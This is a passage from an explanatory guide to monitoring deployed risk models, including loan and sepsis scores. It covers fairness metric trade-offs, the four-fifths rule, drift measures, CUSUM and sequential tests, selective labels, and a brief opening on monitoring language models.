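The bank could close the gap by lending to some of them. Since it can't distinguish them from other applicants with the same score, it would have to choose at random among the 2,200 people in group B with a score of 20%. Approving about 648 of them would bring group B's good borrowers up to a 65% chance of a loan. Some 518 of the 648 would repay and 130 would default. Equal opportunity would now hold, but 6.8% of approved borrowers in group B would default, compared with 2% in group A. (Fair-lending law may also forbid the bank to treat people with the same score differently because of their group.)

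Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that explains the conflict. In lending terms, let $p$ be the share of a group who would default, and let $PPV$ be the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. $FNR$ is the share of would-be defaulters whom the bank approves by mistake, and $FPR$ is the share of good borrowers whom it refuses by mistake. Then

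$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

The derivation starts with the share $1-FNR$ of would-be defaulters whom the bank correctly refuses. Multiplying this share by $(1-PPV)/PPV$ gives the number of good borrowers refused per would-be defaulter. Multiplying again by $p/(1-p)$, the number of would-be defaulters per good borrower, gives the share of all good borrowers who are refused.

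In the example, $p$ is 9.2% in group A and 11.9% in group B, so $p/(1-p)$ is 0.101 and 0.135. If refusals were equally reliable in both groups (the same $PPV$) and the bank approved the same share of defaulters in each (the same $FNR$), it would have to refuse good borrowers a third more often in group B than in group A. The gap would disappear only if default rates were equal or the model never refused good borrowers.

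Chouldechova examined COMPAS, a commercial score used in US courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. The data covered 6,150 defendants scored in 2013 and 2014. Within two years, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates were so far apart, ProPublica and Northpointe could each be right about the metric they used.

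Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores themselves. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, people who would default have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who would repay. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same default rate. The example fails the third condition, because borrowers who would repay have an average score of 8.3% in group A and 11.0% in group B. Even meeting all three conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal default rates. The theorem covers any way of assigning risk, so the same limit applies to loan officers as to a model.

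However, the bank could approve more of the 1,760 good borrowers in group B without more defaults if it found information that separated them from the 440 defaulters who share their score. Hardt and colleagues count this in favour of equal opportunity, since the bank has a reason to look for such information.

Until it finds some, the bank's choice of metric determines who is harmed by the model's mistakes. Without the extra loans, 518 people in group B are denied credit they would have repaid. With them, 130 people take on debts they can't pay, and the bank loses money. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a way to resolve such conflicts, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The bank can still track all three metrics despite the proofs, but it can't promise to pass them all, so it has to decide in advance which failures it will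 act on.

Equal outcome rates don't remove every problem either. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will deteriorate. In the first group, the hospital's model gives 200 patients a risk of 42% and the other 800 a risk of 2%. The second group is harder to predict, and the model gives everyone in it a risk of 10%. Both sets of scores are calibrated. But if the hospital offers extra nursing to the 200 patients with the highest scores, all of them will come from the first group. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes how groups that are harder to predict get less extreme scores and are likely to be under-represented when an organisation selects people by risk.

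### The four-fifths rule

Many fairness tools would flag the bank's approval ratio of 0.75 because they set the threshold at 0.8. That threshold comes from a rule of thumb in US hiring guidelines, which several federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Department of Justice, adopted on 25 August 1978, according to EEOC's *Questions & Answers*. The text is still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Under the rule, a hiring rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if an employer hires half of the men who apply, hiring fewer than 40% of the women would generally count as such evidence.

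Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, examined how computer scientists turned the rule into a general test of algorithms. They describe the original as a rule that regulators with limited resources use outside court, and only for employment. They say there is no evidence that other areas have adopted it. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find discrimination. A lender's ratio, whether 0.79 or 0.81, therefore doesn't establish whether it has complied with the law.

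Nevertheless, six of the seven toolkits they surveyed in early 2022 suggested an 80% threshold. One of the six was a product for monitoring mortgages. Another, Aequitas, also applied the threshold to differences in error rates, which aren't part of the hiring rule. The seventh toolkit, Microsoft's Fairlearn, suggested no threshold. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for one there and, finding none, had taken 80% from IBM's toolkit.

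Watkins and colleagues also point out that the ratio changes if you count refusals instead of approvals. Suppose a bank approves 96% of one group and 90% of another. The approval ratio is 0.94, which looks harmless, but the bank refuses people in the second group two and a half times as often.

The rule may not last even in employment. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring. A bank can still use 0.8 or 0.9 as its own threshold for investigating, as long as it doesn't present the number as a legal test.

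### Small groups and missing data

With thousands of applicants in each group, chance has little effect on the ratio, and the bank's 0.75 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.78. But a small lender, or a large one looking at a single region, might have only 100 applicants from group B. The formula used for a single day's applicants then gives a 45% approval rate a standard error (a typical chance movement) of about five percentage points. The underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 55%, and the ratio anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9.

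That makes a simple threshold unreliable. Suppose the long-run ratio is 0.85, and the bank investigates whenever the monthly figure falls below 0.8. With 100 applicants a month from group B, chance alone would trigger an investigation about one month in four. The bank could pool several months, but would then find real problems later. It could also combine several small ethnic groups into one, but a high approval rate in one group can then hide a low rate in another.

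Very large lenders have the opposite problem. With 100,000 applicants in each group, a difference between 60% and 59% is almost certainly not due to chance, but it may be too small to justify action. A good threshold therefore specifies how large a gap must be to matter and how sure the bank must be that the gap is real.

All of this assumes that the bank knows who belongs to which group. Leaving race out of the model doesn't remove the need to know it, because, as Hardt and colleagues note, other inputs can reveal it. An address may do so in a segregated city. Chen and colleagues point out that EU data-protection law leaves each country to define the protected groups, so a bank that works across Europe has no common standard for what to collect.

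One workaround is to infer an applicant's group from a name and address, but random errors mix the groups and make their approval rates look more alike. Suppose the method is wrong for one in five people in each group, whether or not the bank approved them. Of the 4,400 people labelled B, 1,200 would really belong to A, and of the 5,600 labelled A, 800 would really belong to B. The measured approval rates would be 49% for B and 58% for A, a ratio of 0.85. The true ratio is 0.75, so a bank with a threshold of 0.8 would miss the problem.

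Errors that aren't random can exaggerate the gap. Suppose the method mislabels only 800 members of group B, who live in richer areas where most people belong to A, and the bank approves 65% of them. It approves only 40% of the members of B whom the method labels correctly, so the ratio appears to be 0.66. Before relying on inferred groups, a bank should test the method on customers who have stated their group and check whether those it mislabels are more or less likely to get a loan.

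### Whether the number measures the value

A precise metric can still measure the wrong thing. A measure is *valid* if it captures the quality it is named after, and *reliable* if it does so consistently. Rismani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that many measures of AI ethics lack validity, reliability, or both.

They also set out the steps that connect a measurement to a harm. In lending, for example, a bank measures how its model distributes approvals. An uneven distribution is a *hazard*, a condition that could lead to harm. The harm is what happens to people, such as a family being unable to buy a home. Of the fairness measures in their review, 87.5% assess the model or its output. Such a metric may be a good early warning of harm, but someone has to show the connection.

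The outcome label can also be invalid. For COMPAS, Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending as "future arrest", which is not the same as future crime. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a score could overstate that group's risk of committing crimes and still be perfectly calibrated to arrests. With loans, the bank partly causes the defaults it records. If it charges group B higher interest, more of group B's borrowers will fall behind, and its records will then seem to justify the higher interest. The approval-rate ratio has the advantage of not depending on the label.

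Human oversight is just as easy to mismeasure. A hospital might track the share of sepsis alerts that a nurse acknowledges, and reach 100% because nurses click the alerts away unread. It would learn more by running an exercise that includes some deliberately wrong scores and counting how many staff catch. Rismani and colleagues also found it hard to tell which hazards a measure indicates when it relies on people's own perceptions, as about 17% of the measures they collected do. For example, an applicant may be satisfied with an explanation that is clear but false.

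An operator can check a metric by asking how it could improve while the harm got worse. If there is an easy answer, as with the nurses' clicks, the operator needs a second metric alongside the first.

### Writing the specification

A short document can record all of these choices. The one below has nine entries, with invented examples for a loan model and a sepsis score.

| Entry | Loan model | Sepsis score |
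|---|---|---|
| Value | Fairness | Safety |
| Harm | People in group B can't get loans they would repay | Patients with sepsis get treatment late |
| Metric | Approval rate for B divided by the rate for A, with a 95% interval | Share of confirmed sepsis cases flagged before treatment began |
| Population | All completed applications for personal loans | Adult inpatients who did not arrive with sepsis |
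| Data source | Decision log; applicants' own statements of their group, with the share missing | Alert log; diagnoses confirmed by doctors |
| Frequency | Monthly, and after any change of model or cut-off | Monthly, and after any software update |
| Threshold | Ratio below 0.9, with the whole interval below 1 | Five percentage points below the level at launch |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending, with a named deputy | Senior doctor responsible for sepsis care |
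| Action | Compare similar applicants within ten working days; if the gap remains unexplained, review the cut-off | Review the missed cases within a week; warn the wards; decide whether to suspend the score |

Writing the harm next to the metric makes any mismatch between them easy to see. The loan model's metric counts everyone the bank refuses, but the harm affects only those who would have repaid. The bank might accept this mismatch because the ratio is available every month, and check the ratio once a year by lending to a sample of people it would normally refuse.

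The population entry can affect whether a problem shows up in the metric. In an example from Watkins and colleagues, an investigator could compare the number of women firefighters in Brooklyn with the number of women living in Brooklyn or in all of New York City. They report that some discrimination cases failed because the comparison population was too broad. A bank could similarly make a problem with one loan product look smaller by averaging results across all its loan products.

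*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, combines weekly or monthly reviews with extra ones after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a system update. Under the framework, senior clinicians and safety teams interpret the readings, which includes telling random variation from real drift.

An owner also needs time to do the work. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), on the exchange of health data between providers, proposes putting one executive and one operational deputy in charge of monitoring access logs. It also proposes having reviewers on duty at least five days a week and limiting their backlog to two weeks, so a manager can check whether anyone is dealing with the alerts.

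The action entry should cover the worst case. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes interview questions for assessors to ask an organisation's leaders, such as who is monitoring the system and what would make the leaders shut it down. A hospital that hasn't decided when to shut a system down will have to decide during an emergency.

Software can apply parts of a specification automatically. *Policy Cards* (2025) describes a machine-readable format, with an example for a system that sorts incoming patients by urgency. The system raises a flag if its confidence is below 0.8, if any vital sign is missing, if intake takes more than 300 seconds or if a measure of bias drift reaches 0.1. A clinical governance board reviews the results every 14 days, and sorting a patient without recorded vital signs triggers a plan for withdrawing the change. A missing vital sign is easy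 to define, but the board can't interpret the 0.1 limit on bias drift unless the groups, the formula and the reasons for the number are written beside it.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends setting tolerances for false alarms and missed problems, then recalibrating thresholds at fixed intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after major changes. This is sensible, but if the threshold is a drop from a baseline, repeated resets can hide a slow decline. If the share of sepsis cases that the score catches falls by one percentage point each quarter, and the hospital resets the baseline every time, an alarm set for a five-point drop will never go off, even though the share will have fallen eight points after two years. The specification should therefore keep the launch level as a permanent comparison and record who approved each new baseline and why.

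## Detecting change when outcomes arrive late

A bank has an applicant's details, the model's score and the decision within seconds, but it can take a year or more to find out whether the decision was right. Default usually means three missed payments in a 12-month cycle, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). If a bank takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5%, it has to wait until the year ends to check whether about five defaulted. A hospital often learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, but it doesn't learn every outcome. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* tracks a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and notes that its count of readmissions may leave out patients who went back to a different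 hospital.

Much real-time monitoring of ethics therefore tracks substitutes for outcomes. The bank can compare approval rates today, but it can't compare how it treated good borrowers until it knows who repaid. Until then, the operator can look for changes in the applicants and their scores, or try to estimate the missing outcomes.

### Measuring drift in the inputs

The usual measure of data drift in credit scoring is the *population stability index* (PSI). The bank sorts applicants into groups, by age for example, and compares each group's share today with its share when the developer built the model. If $q_j$ is the expected share of group $j$ and $p_j$ is the actual share,

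$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Suppose the bank launches a phone app and attracts younger applicants.

| Age | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 45 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| 30 to 45 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Under 30 | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

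As a rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. In this example, the share of applicants under 30 has grown by half, yet the PSI is still below 0.1. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a measure that is easier to explain to managers, the sum of the smaller of the old and new shares in each group. Here, the old and new populations overlap by 40% + 30% + 20% = 90%.

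The rule of thumb uses the same cut-offs regardless of how many applicants or groups there are. With ten groups and 100 applicants, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09, compared with about 0.001 for 10,000 applicants. The PSI for a real change can also fall on either side of a cut-off. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a shift designed to have a PSI of about 0.25, and 27.5% of the samples fell below that value. PSI also becomes infinite if a group disappears entirely.

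Replacing the rule of thumb with a test of statistical significance creates the same problem the large lender has, because in large samples even trivial differences can be significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank whose customers go from 50% male to 50.5% male, with 100,000 people in each sample. Under a standard test, a change this large has only a 0.15% probability of arising by chance, so it would set off an alarm.

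### Harmless drift and hidden harm

Drift doesn't necessarily make a model worse. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* took a Scottish model fitted to data up to May 2014 and tested it on patients as late as May 2017. The patients were getting older, so their risk scores rose, which could have set off an alarm based on the distribution of scores. But the model still ranked patients essentially as well as before.

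People are also poor judges of which changes will harm a model's accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, altered pictures of handwritten digits by blurring them, drawing zigzags over them or moving the digit within the frame. Only moving the digit consistently and seriously reduced the accuracy of a model trained on clean pictures, even though it looks like the mildest change.

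The same drift reading can also have different causes. Suppose a bank's model treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit file for marketing, every applicant gains an enquiry, and the bank's drift index rises just as it would if people in financial trouble had started to apply. Refusing more applicants is right only if they are in financial trouble, so the operator has to investigate the cause of the rise.

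Harm without visible drift is more worrying. Concept drift, such as the effect of a rise in interest rates, can leave the inputs looking normal while the model underestimates risk. Two changes can also cancel out in the average predicted risk. If one attribute moves applicants towards lower scores and another offsets this by moving them towards higher scores, an operator who watches only the average will see no change.

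Even some measures of results can miss the start of a decline. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems over time, found that calibration deteriorated earlier than the models' ability to rank patients by risk. A model can still rank patients correctly when those it scores at 10% actually have a 15% risk. A hospital that tracks only the ranking won't notice the change, although a fixed cut-off of 10% would now miss patients it was meant to catch.

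Input drift is still worth tracking because it can be measured before outcomes are known. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) treats it as an early indicator of concept drift when outcome labels come late. Input drift is a reason to examine a model more closely, but it isn't enough to conclude whether the model is failing. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that US and European authorities emphasize monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance, though FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes research on tools for doing so.

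### Control charts for results

Once outcomes start to come in, the operator needs a way to tell a lasting rise in errors from an ordinary bad week. A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, does this by adding up small excesses over time. If $x$ is this week's error rate,

$$S_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\; S_{\text{old}} + x - \text{baseline} - k)$$

The allowance $k$ is the excess the operator is willing to ignore each week. The chart raises an alarm when $S$ goes above a limit $h$. With a baseline of 5%, $k = 1$ and $h = 5$, a run of bad weeks looks like this:

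| Week | Error rate (%) | Error rate − 5 − 1 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 7 (alarm) |

A simpler rule that reacted only to a weekly rate above 10% would never have raised an alarm during this period. Also, because $S$ can't go below zero, a year of excellent results doesn't delay the chart's next alarm.

The right values of $k$ and $h$ depend on the number of cases. If the hospital has 200 cases a week and the true error rate stays at 5%, this chart will give a false alarm only once every few years. With 50 cases a week, it will give one about every 15 weeks.

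Rare outcomes need a lot of data. Suppose a bank wants to detect a rise in its default rate from 2% to 3%, using a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of success. The number of loans it needs in each of the two periods it compares is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.03 \times 0.97)}{(0.03-0.02)^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

These have to be matured loans, meaning old enough for the bank to know the outcome. A bank that makes 500 loans a month needs nearly eight months to make 3,800 of them, then another 12 months for the last ones to mature. By then it has made almost 10,000 loans under the worse conditions. Once all of those have matured, about 100 more borrowers will have defaulted than at the old rate. The bank could get an answer sooner by counting payments missed in the first three months, but it would first need to use older loans to check that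 early missed payments predict default.

### Constant checking and false alarms

An organisation that runs 50 models and performs 20 checks a day on each, all at the 5% significance level, makes 1,000 checks a day. Even if nothing is wrong with any of the models, it will get about 50 false alarms a day. People who try to investigate that many will soon start to ignore alarms, including the real ones.

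Repeating even a single check as data accumulate makes false alarms more likely. An ordinary 5% test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when it is run once, with a sample size fixed in advance. If an operator runs it every morning and acts on the first significant result, each day adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a standard confidence bound that should have been wrong 10% of the time. Its error rate stayed at that level when they looked once, but quickly exceeded it when they recalculated the bound after every observation.

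One remedy is to divide the error allowance among the checks, for example with half of the 5% going to the first check, a quarter to the second and so on. This controls false alarms, but later checks become so strict that they can miss real problems. It also doesn't account for today's data mostly overlapping with yesterday's.

*Sequential tests* avoid this by keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set limit, however often the operator checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas use labelled cases from before deployment to calculate the model's highest plausible error rate at that time. As new outcomes arrive, they calculate the lowest plausible average error rate since launch. The alarm goes off when the second number exceeds the first by more than a tolerance set in advance. If the highest plausible original rate is 12% and the tolerance is five points, the alarm goes off when the lowest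 plausible average since launch rises above 17%. The method ignores harmless drift and works with outcomes that arrive late and in batches.

For the organisation with 50 models, 1,000 sequential monitors at the 5% level would produce at most about 50 false alarms over the whole time they run, instead of 50 a day.

Because the test uses the average error rate since launch, it is slow to detect a late decline. If a model's error rate is 10% for a year and then rises to 20%, the average takes another year to reach 15%, even if every outcome is known. Starting a new test at regular intervals solves this but weakens the guarantee. The operator gets a minimum average time between false alarms, which is 20 checks at the 5% level, instead of a limit on the chance of ever having one.

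### Testing fairness by betting

Sequential tests can also compare groups. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a sceptic who starts with one unit of money and bets that a model treats two groups differently. For each pair of decisions, one from each group, her money changes by the factor

$$1 + \lambda(\hat{Y}^0 - \hat{Y}^1)$$

where each $\hat{Y}$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and $\lambda$ is the stake, which she must choose before she sees the decisions. If the model approves both groups at the same rate, she has no way to make money on average. A theorem known as Ville's inequality says that her chance of ever multiplying her money by 20 is then at most 1 in 20. If she does reach 20, the auditor can reject the claim of equal treatment at the 5% level.

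If a bank approves 66% of men and 60% of women, a sceptic who knew the best stake from the start (about 0.13) would need around 780 pairs on average to detect the gap. If 30 women apply each day, that takes 26 days. In practice she has to learn the stake from the data, so detection takes longer. The delay is roughly proportional to one over the square of the gap, so a gap half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

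Allowing a tolerance makes the test even slower, because the delay then depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. If the real gap is six points and the tolerance is four, only two points are left to detect, and the delay is roughly nine times as long as with no tolerance. A bank that sets a large tolerance to avoid trivial alarms will also be slow to detect gaps just above it.

Chugg and colleagues compared the method with conventional tests on data about credit defaults, incomes and health insurance. Testing each new batch without adjusting for repeated testing produced far too many false alarms, and dividing the error allowance among the batches generally took longer than betting. They used equal opportunity as the fairness metric. With that metric, a real bank would need to know who repaid before it could place a bet, so the year's wait for outcomes adds to the delay in the test.

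### What a falling performance figure may mean

A monthly performance figure can move a lot without any change in how well the model's scores predict outcomes. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) studied models that predict mortgage prepayment, which is when a borrower pays off a loan early, usually to refinance, using data on 1.3 million loans held by the US mortgage company Freddie Mac between 1999 and 2025. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, and a model's predictions can be too low for all borrowers even though it still identifies which ones are most likely to prepay.

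To separate the two, Xu takes the number of prepayments in a month as given and looks only at which loans prepaid. If the link between scores and prepayment is intact, high-scoring loans should make up the expected share of prepayments. Xu then simulated months in which this link never changed, keeping the real loans and the real number of prepayments. For a model retrained every January, the simulations reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in AUC between 2004 and 2015. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random loan that prepaid above one that didn't.) The figure was 70% in later data. The estimates are imprecise, with intervals from about 50% or 60% up to 100%, but they suggest that a bank that investigates every dip in AUC will mostly find changes in its loan book.

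If predictions are too low across the board, the bank can adjust their level, but if the scores have become less informative, it needs to examine the model itself. On data from January 2016 onwards, Xu's monitor of the overall level gave its first alarm in January 2018, for both the retrained model and one left unchanged since 2015. In April 2018 another monitor detected that the link between scores and prepayment had weakened in the unchanged model. That is unlikely to be a false alarm, because fewer than 2% of simulations with a constant link set off that monitor at any time over the same 116 months. A third test, for whether the link had fallen below a limit fixed in advance, never raised an alarm. Nobody knows exactly when the change happened, so the dates don't show how long the monitors took to detect it.

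### Estimating accuracy without outcome labels

If outcomes won't arrive for a year, an operator might try to estimate today's accuracy from the inputs and scores. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one approach, *importance weighting*, which takes old cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Suppose a credit model was right about 95% of established customers and 80% of new ones, and new customers have gone from 20% of applicants to 50%. The estimated accuracy falls from 92% to 87.5%, which the operator can calculate on the first day.

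Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) explains two of them. *Difference of confidence* assumes that accuracy falls by about as much as average confidence does. *Average thresholded confidence* counts predictions below a certain confidence as wrong and the rest as right.

Importance weighting corrects for a change in the mix of cases, but it assumes that each kind of case still has the same chance of each outcome, so it can't warn an operator about concept drift. If interest rates rise and new customers start defaulting more often, the estimate stays at 87.5%, because the calculation still uses last year's outcomes for new customers. Estimates based on the model's confidence have the same weakness. A model that gives 5,000 borrowers a 2% risk each predicts 100 defaults among them, and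 it will still predict 100 if the true number doubles.

The assumption remains even when a test adds a tolerance and a sequential guarantee. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes a test that uses only inputs and aims to control false alarms. But *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods rely on assumptions about the model's calibration, which are hard to check without labels.

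Zhang and colleagues combine a few true labels with many estimated ones. A second model predicts the outcomes of unlabelled cases, and the true labels show how far off its predictions are. Suppose the predictions give the hospital's score an error rate of 8% on 1,000 unreviewed cases. On 100 cases that doctors have reviewed, the predictions give an error rate of 7%, but the true rate is 10%. The corrected estimate is 8% + (10% − 7%) = 11%. This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, though a poor model makes it less precise.

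In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an image classifier received gradually noisier pictures, with one true label and 15 unlabelled pictures at each step. Its error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. A method using only the true labels raised an alarm at about step 800, and one that combined them with guesses for the unlabelled pictures did so at about step 760, cutting the delay by about a fifth. A monitor without any labels never raised an alarm during the experiment. The experiment allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is higher than many organisations would accept, and requiring a lower chance would mean a longer wait.

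*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) also adds unlabelled data to a betting test. A hospital could use such methods by paying doctors to review a random sample of each week's cases. They would help a lender much less, because they assume that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population at the same time. A bank has labels only for applicants it approved a year ago.

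### When acting on a prediction hides the outcome

Sometimes the outcome needed to check a prediction never arrives, because staff act on the prediction and change what happens. Suppose a sepsis score gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating. Nurses respond quickly, doctors prescribe antibiotics, and only 15 patients get worse. On a chart of predicted and actual outcomes, the model appears to have overestimated the risk, and more effective treatment would make the overestimate look larger. The model may have been right about what would have happened without treatment, but the hospital can't observe that.

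A prediction can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital uses a predicted chance of survival to decide who gets an intensive-care bed. Patients with low scores don't get a bed, more of them die, and the score appears to have been right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines cases like this, in which a model still performs well after deployment even though using it has harmed patients. It also finds that a decline in a model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients can be a sign that the model is helping. A hospital that monitors only accuracy could therefore withdraw a useful model or keep a harmful one.

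A lender can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because the model's own decisions determine which outcomes the lender sees. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that a model trained only on accepted applicants performs worse when a bank uses it to screen all applicants.

Missing outcomes can make a fairness metric almost uninformative. In the earlier example, a bank approved 3,600 of 6,000 people in group A and 1,800 of 4,000 in group B. After a year, it knows that 3,528 of the approved borrowers in A and 1,764 in B repaid. It doesn't know how many of the 2,400 people it refused in A or the 2,200 in B would have repaid. If all of them would have, the bank approved 60% of A's good borrowers and 44% of B's. If none would have, it approved 100% of both. Without further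 assumptions, the bank can't tell which group it treated worse. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how much can still be learned about accuracy and fairness from such data.

Decisions can both change people's outcomes and determine which outcomes become visible. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models this combination, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates it for a lender. In the simulation, borrowers gained a point of credit score if they repaid and lost a point if they defaulted, while refused applicants' scores stayed the same. A system trained without access to refused applicants' outcomes became as fair as a comparison system with access to all outcomes. This is encouraging, but real applicants differ in ways no lender records, while the simulated ones differed only in a credit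 score from 1 to 10.

### Monitoring only untreated patients

A hospital could try to avoid the problem by monitoring only the patients who received no extra treatment, since the score's warnings didn't change their outcomes. But most of these patients had low scores, so they aren't typical. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, and the FDA worked out when this approach is still valid.

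The method checks whether untreated patients with a given score still have the outcomes that the score implies, and it uses a form of CUSUM chart to detect a change. It doesn't track overall accuracy, because that would change whenever doctors treated a different mix of patients. The method works only if one of two conditions holds. Either treated and untreated patients with the same score and recorded characteristics would have done equally well without treatment, or any difference between them stays the same over time. Both conditions are hard to check. A doctor who begins to distrust the score may rely more on a symptom that nobody records, and then the untreated group changes just as the model gets worse. In a simulation of that worst case, the chance of detecting the problem fell by 30%.

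Detection time can also depend on how much doctors trust the model. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the model deteriorated mainly for the highest-risk patients, detection took much longer than with doctors who relied less on the score, because hardly any of those patients went untreated. When the model also deteriorated for low-risk patients, heavy trust made little difference.

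Retraining can also delay an alarm. In one simulation with a large change, regular retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 observations. This isn't necessarily bad, since a model that recovers quickly leaves the monitor less to detect, but it means that a long period without alarms doesn't show that nothing has changed.

### The price of seeing hidden outcomes

The surest way to learn what happens without the model's influence is to ignore its recommendation for some people, chosen at random. A bank can lend to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. If about 20% of them would default, it needs around 250 loans to measure that rate to within five percentage points. About 50 of those borrowers would default, which would cost the bank money and might leave them with debts and a damaged credit record. The other 200 or so would repay loans they would otherwise have been refused.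 The bank could reduce the harm by making the loans small and agreeing not to pursue unpaid debt, although borrowers may behave differently under those terms.

In a hospital, the equivalent is to withhold the score from some patients' doctors. Feng and colleagues mention this option for use "when it is deemed ethical". The case for it is strongest when people seriously doubt whether the score still helps, for instance after a change in treatment or a run of unexplained alarms. If good evidence shows that the alerts save lives, withholding them exposes some patients to a known risk so that the hospital can protect others later. Most patients would want a say in that, and an ethics committee should decide on it first.

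Random choice is easier to justify when it is restricted to people near the cut-off. An applicant with a predicted default risk of 8.1% is hardly different from one with 7.9%, so letting chance decide between them is not very unfair to either. But this restriction provides little information about the patients or applicants with the highest scores, and Feng and colleagues found deterioration hardest to detect among the highest-scoring patients.

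Gentler options provide less information. One is *silent deployment*, which means running a model on live data without showing anyone its recommendations. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends this as a first stage because it can test calibration and the number of alerts without affecting care. A hospital can also run a new version silently while the old one remains in use, though the old version will still influence treatment. Once staff start to act on the new scores, the comparison is no longer clean, and the same review recommends comparing patients' results with those of a comparison group treated over the same period.

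Banks can use *reject inference*, which estimates what refused applicants would have done. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes several versions. Some give extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones, while others model the approval decision and the default together. Some banks can also buy credit bureau data on how refused applicants handled other debts. With these methods, a bank doesn't have to make loans it expects to go bad, but most of them substitute an assumption for the missing outcome. If the bank estimates outcomes with the same model it is trying to check, the estimates will seem to confirm that the model was right. Bureau data record real outcomes, but using them requires the bank to keep following people it turned away, who may not expect this and don't benefit from it.

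## Monitoring systems that write text or take actions

A lender can eventually check a model's prediction against whether the borrower repaid, but a hospital that uses AI to draft clinical notes has no single right answer to compare each draft with. Two doctors writing up the same consultation will produce different notes, and both may be good. The hospital has to check narrower things, such as whether the patient takes every drug listed in the note and whether the note leaves out an allergy.

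Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are less predictable than credit-scoring models because the same input can produce different outputs. Rao and colleagues give this as one reason why testing before release isn't enough. An outside supplier often owns the model and may replace it without the deployer's knowledge.

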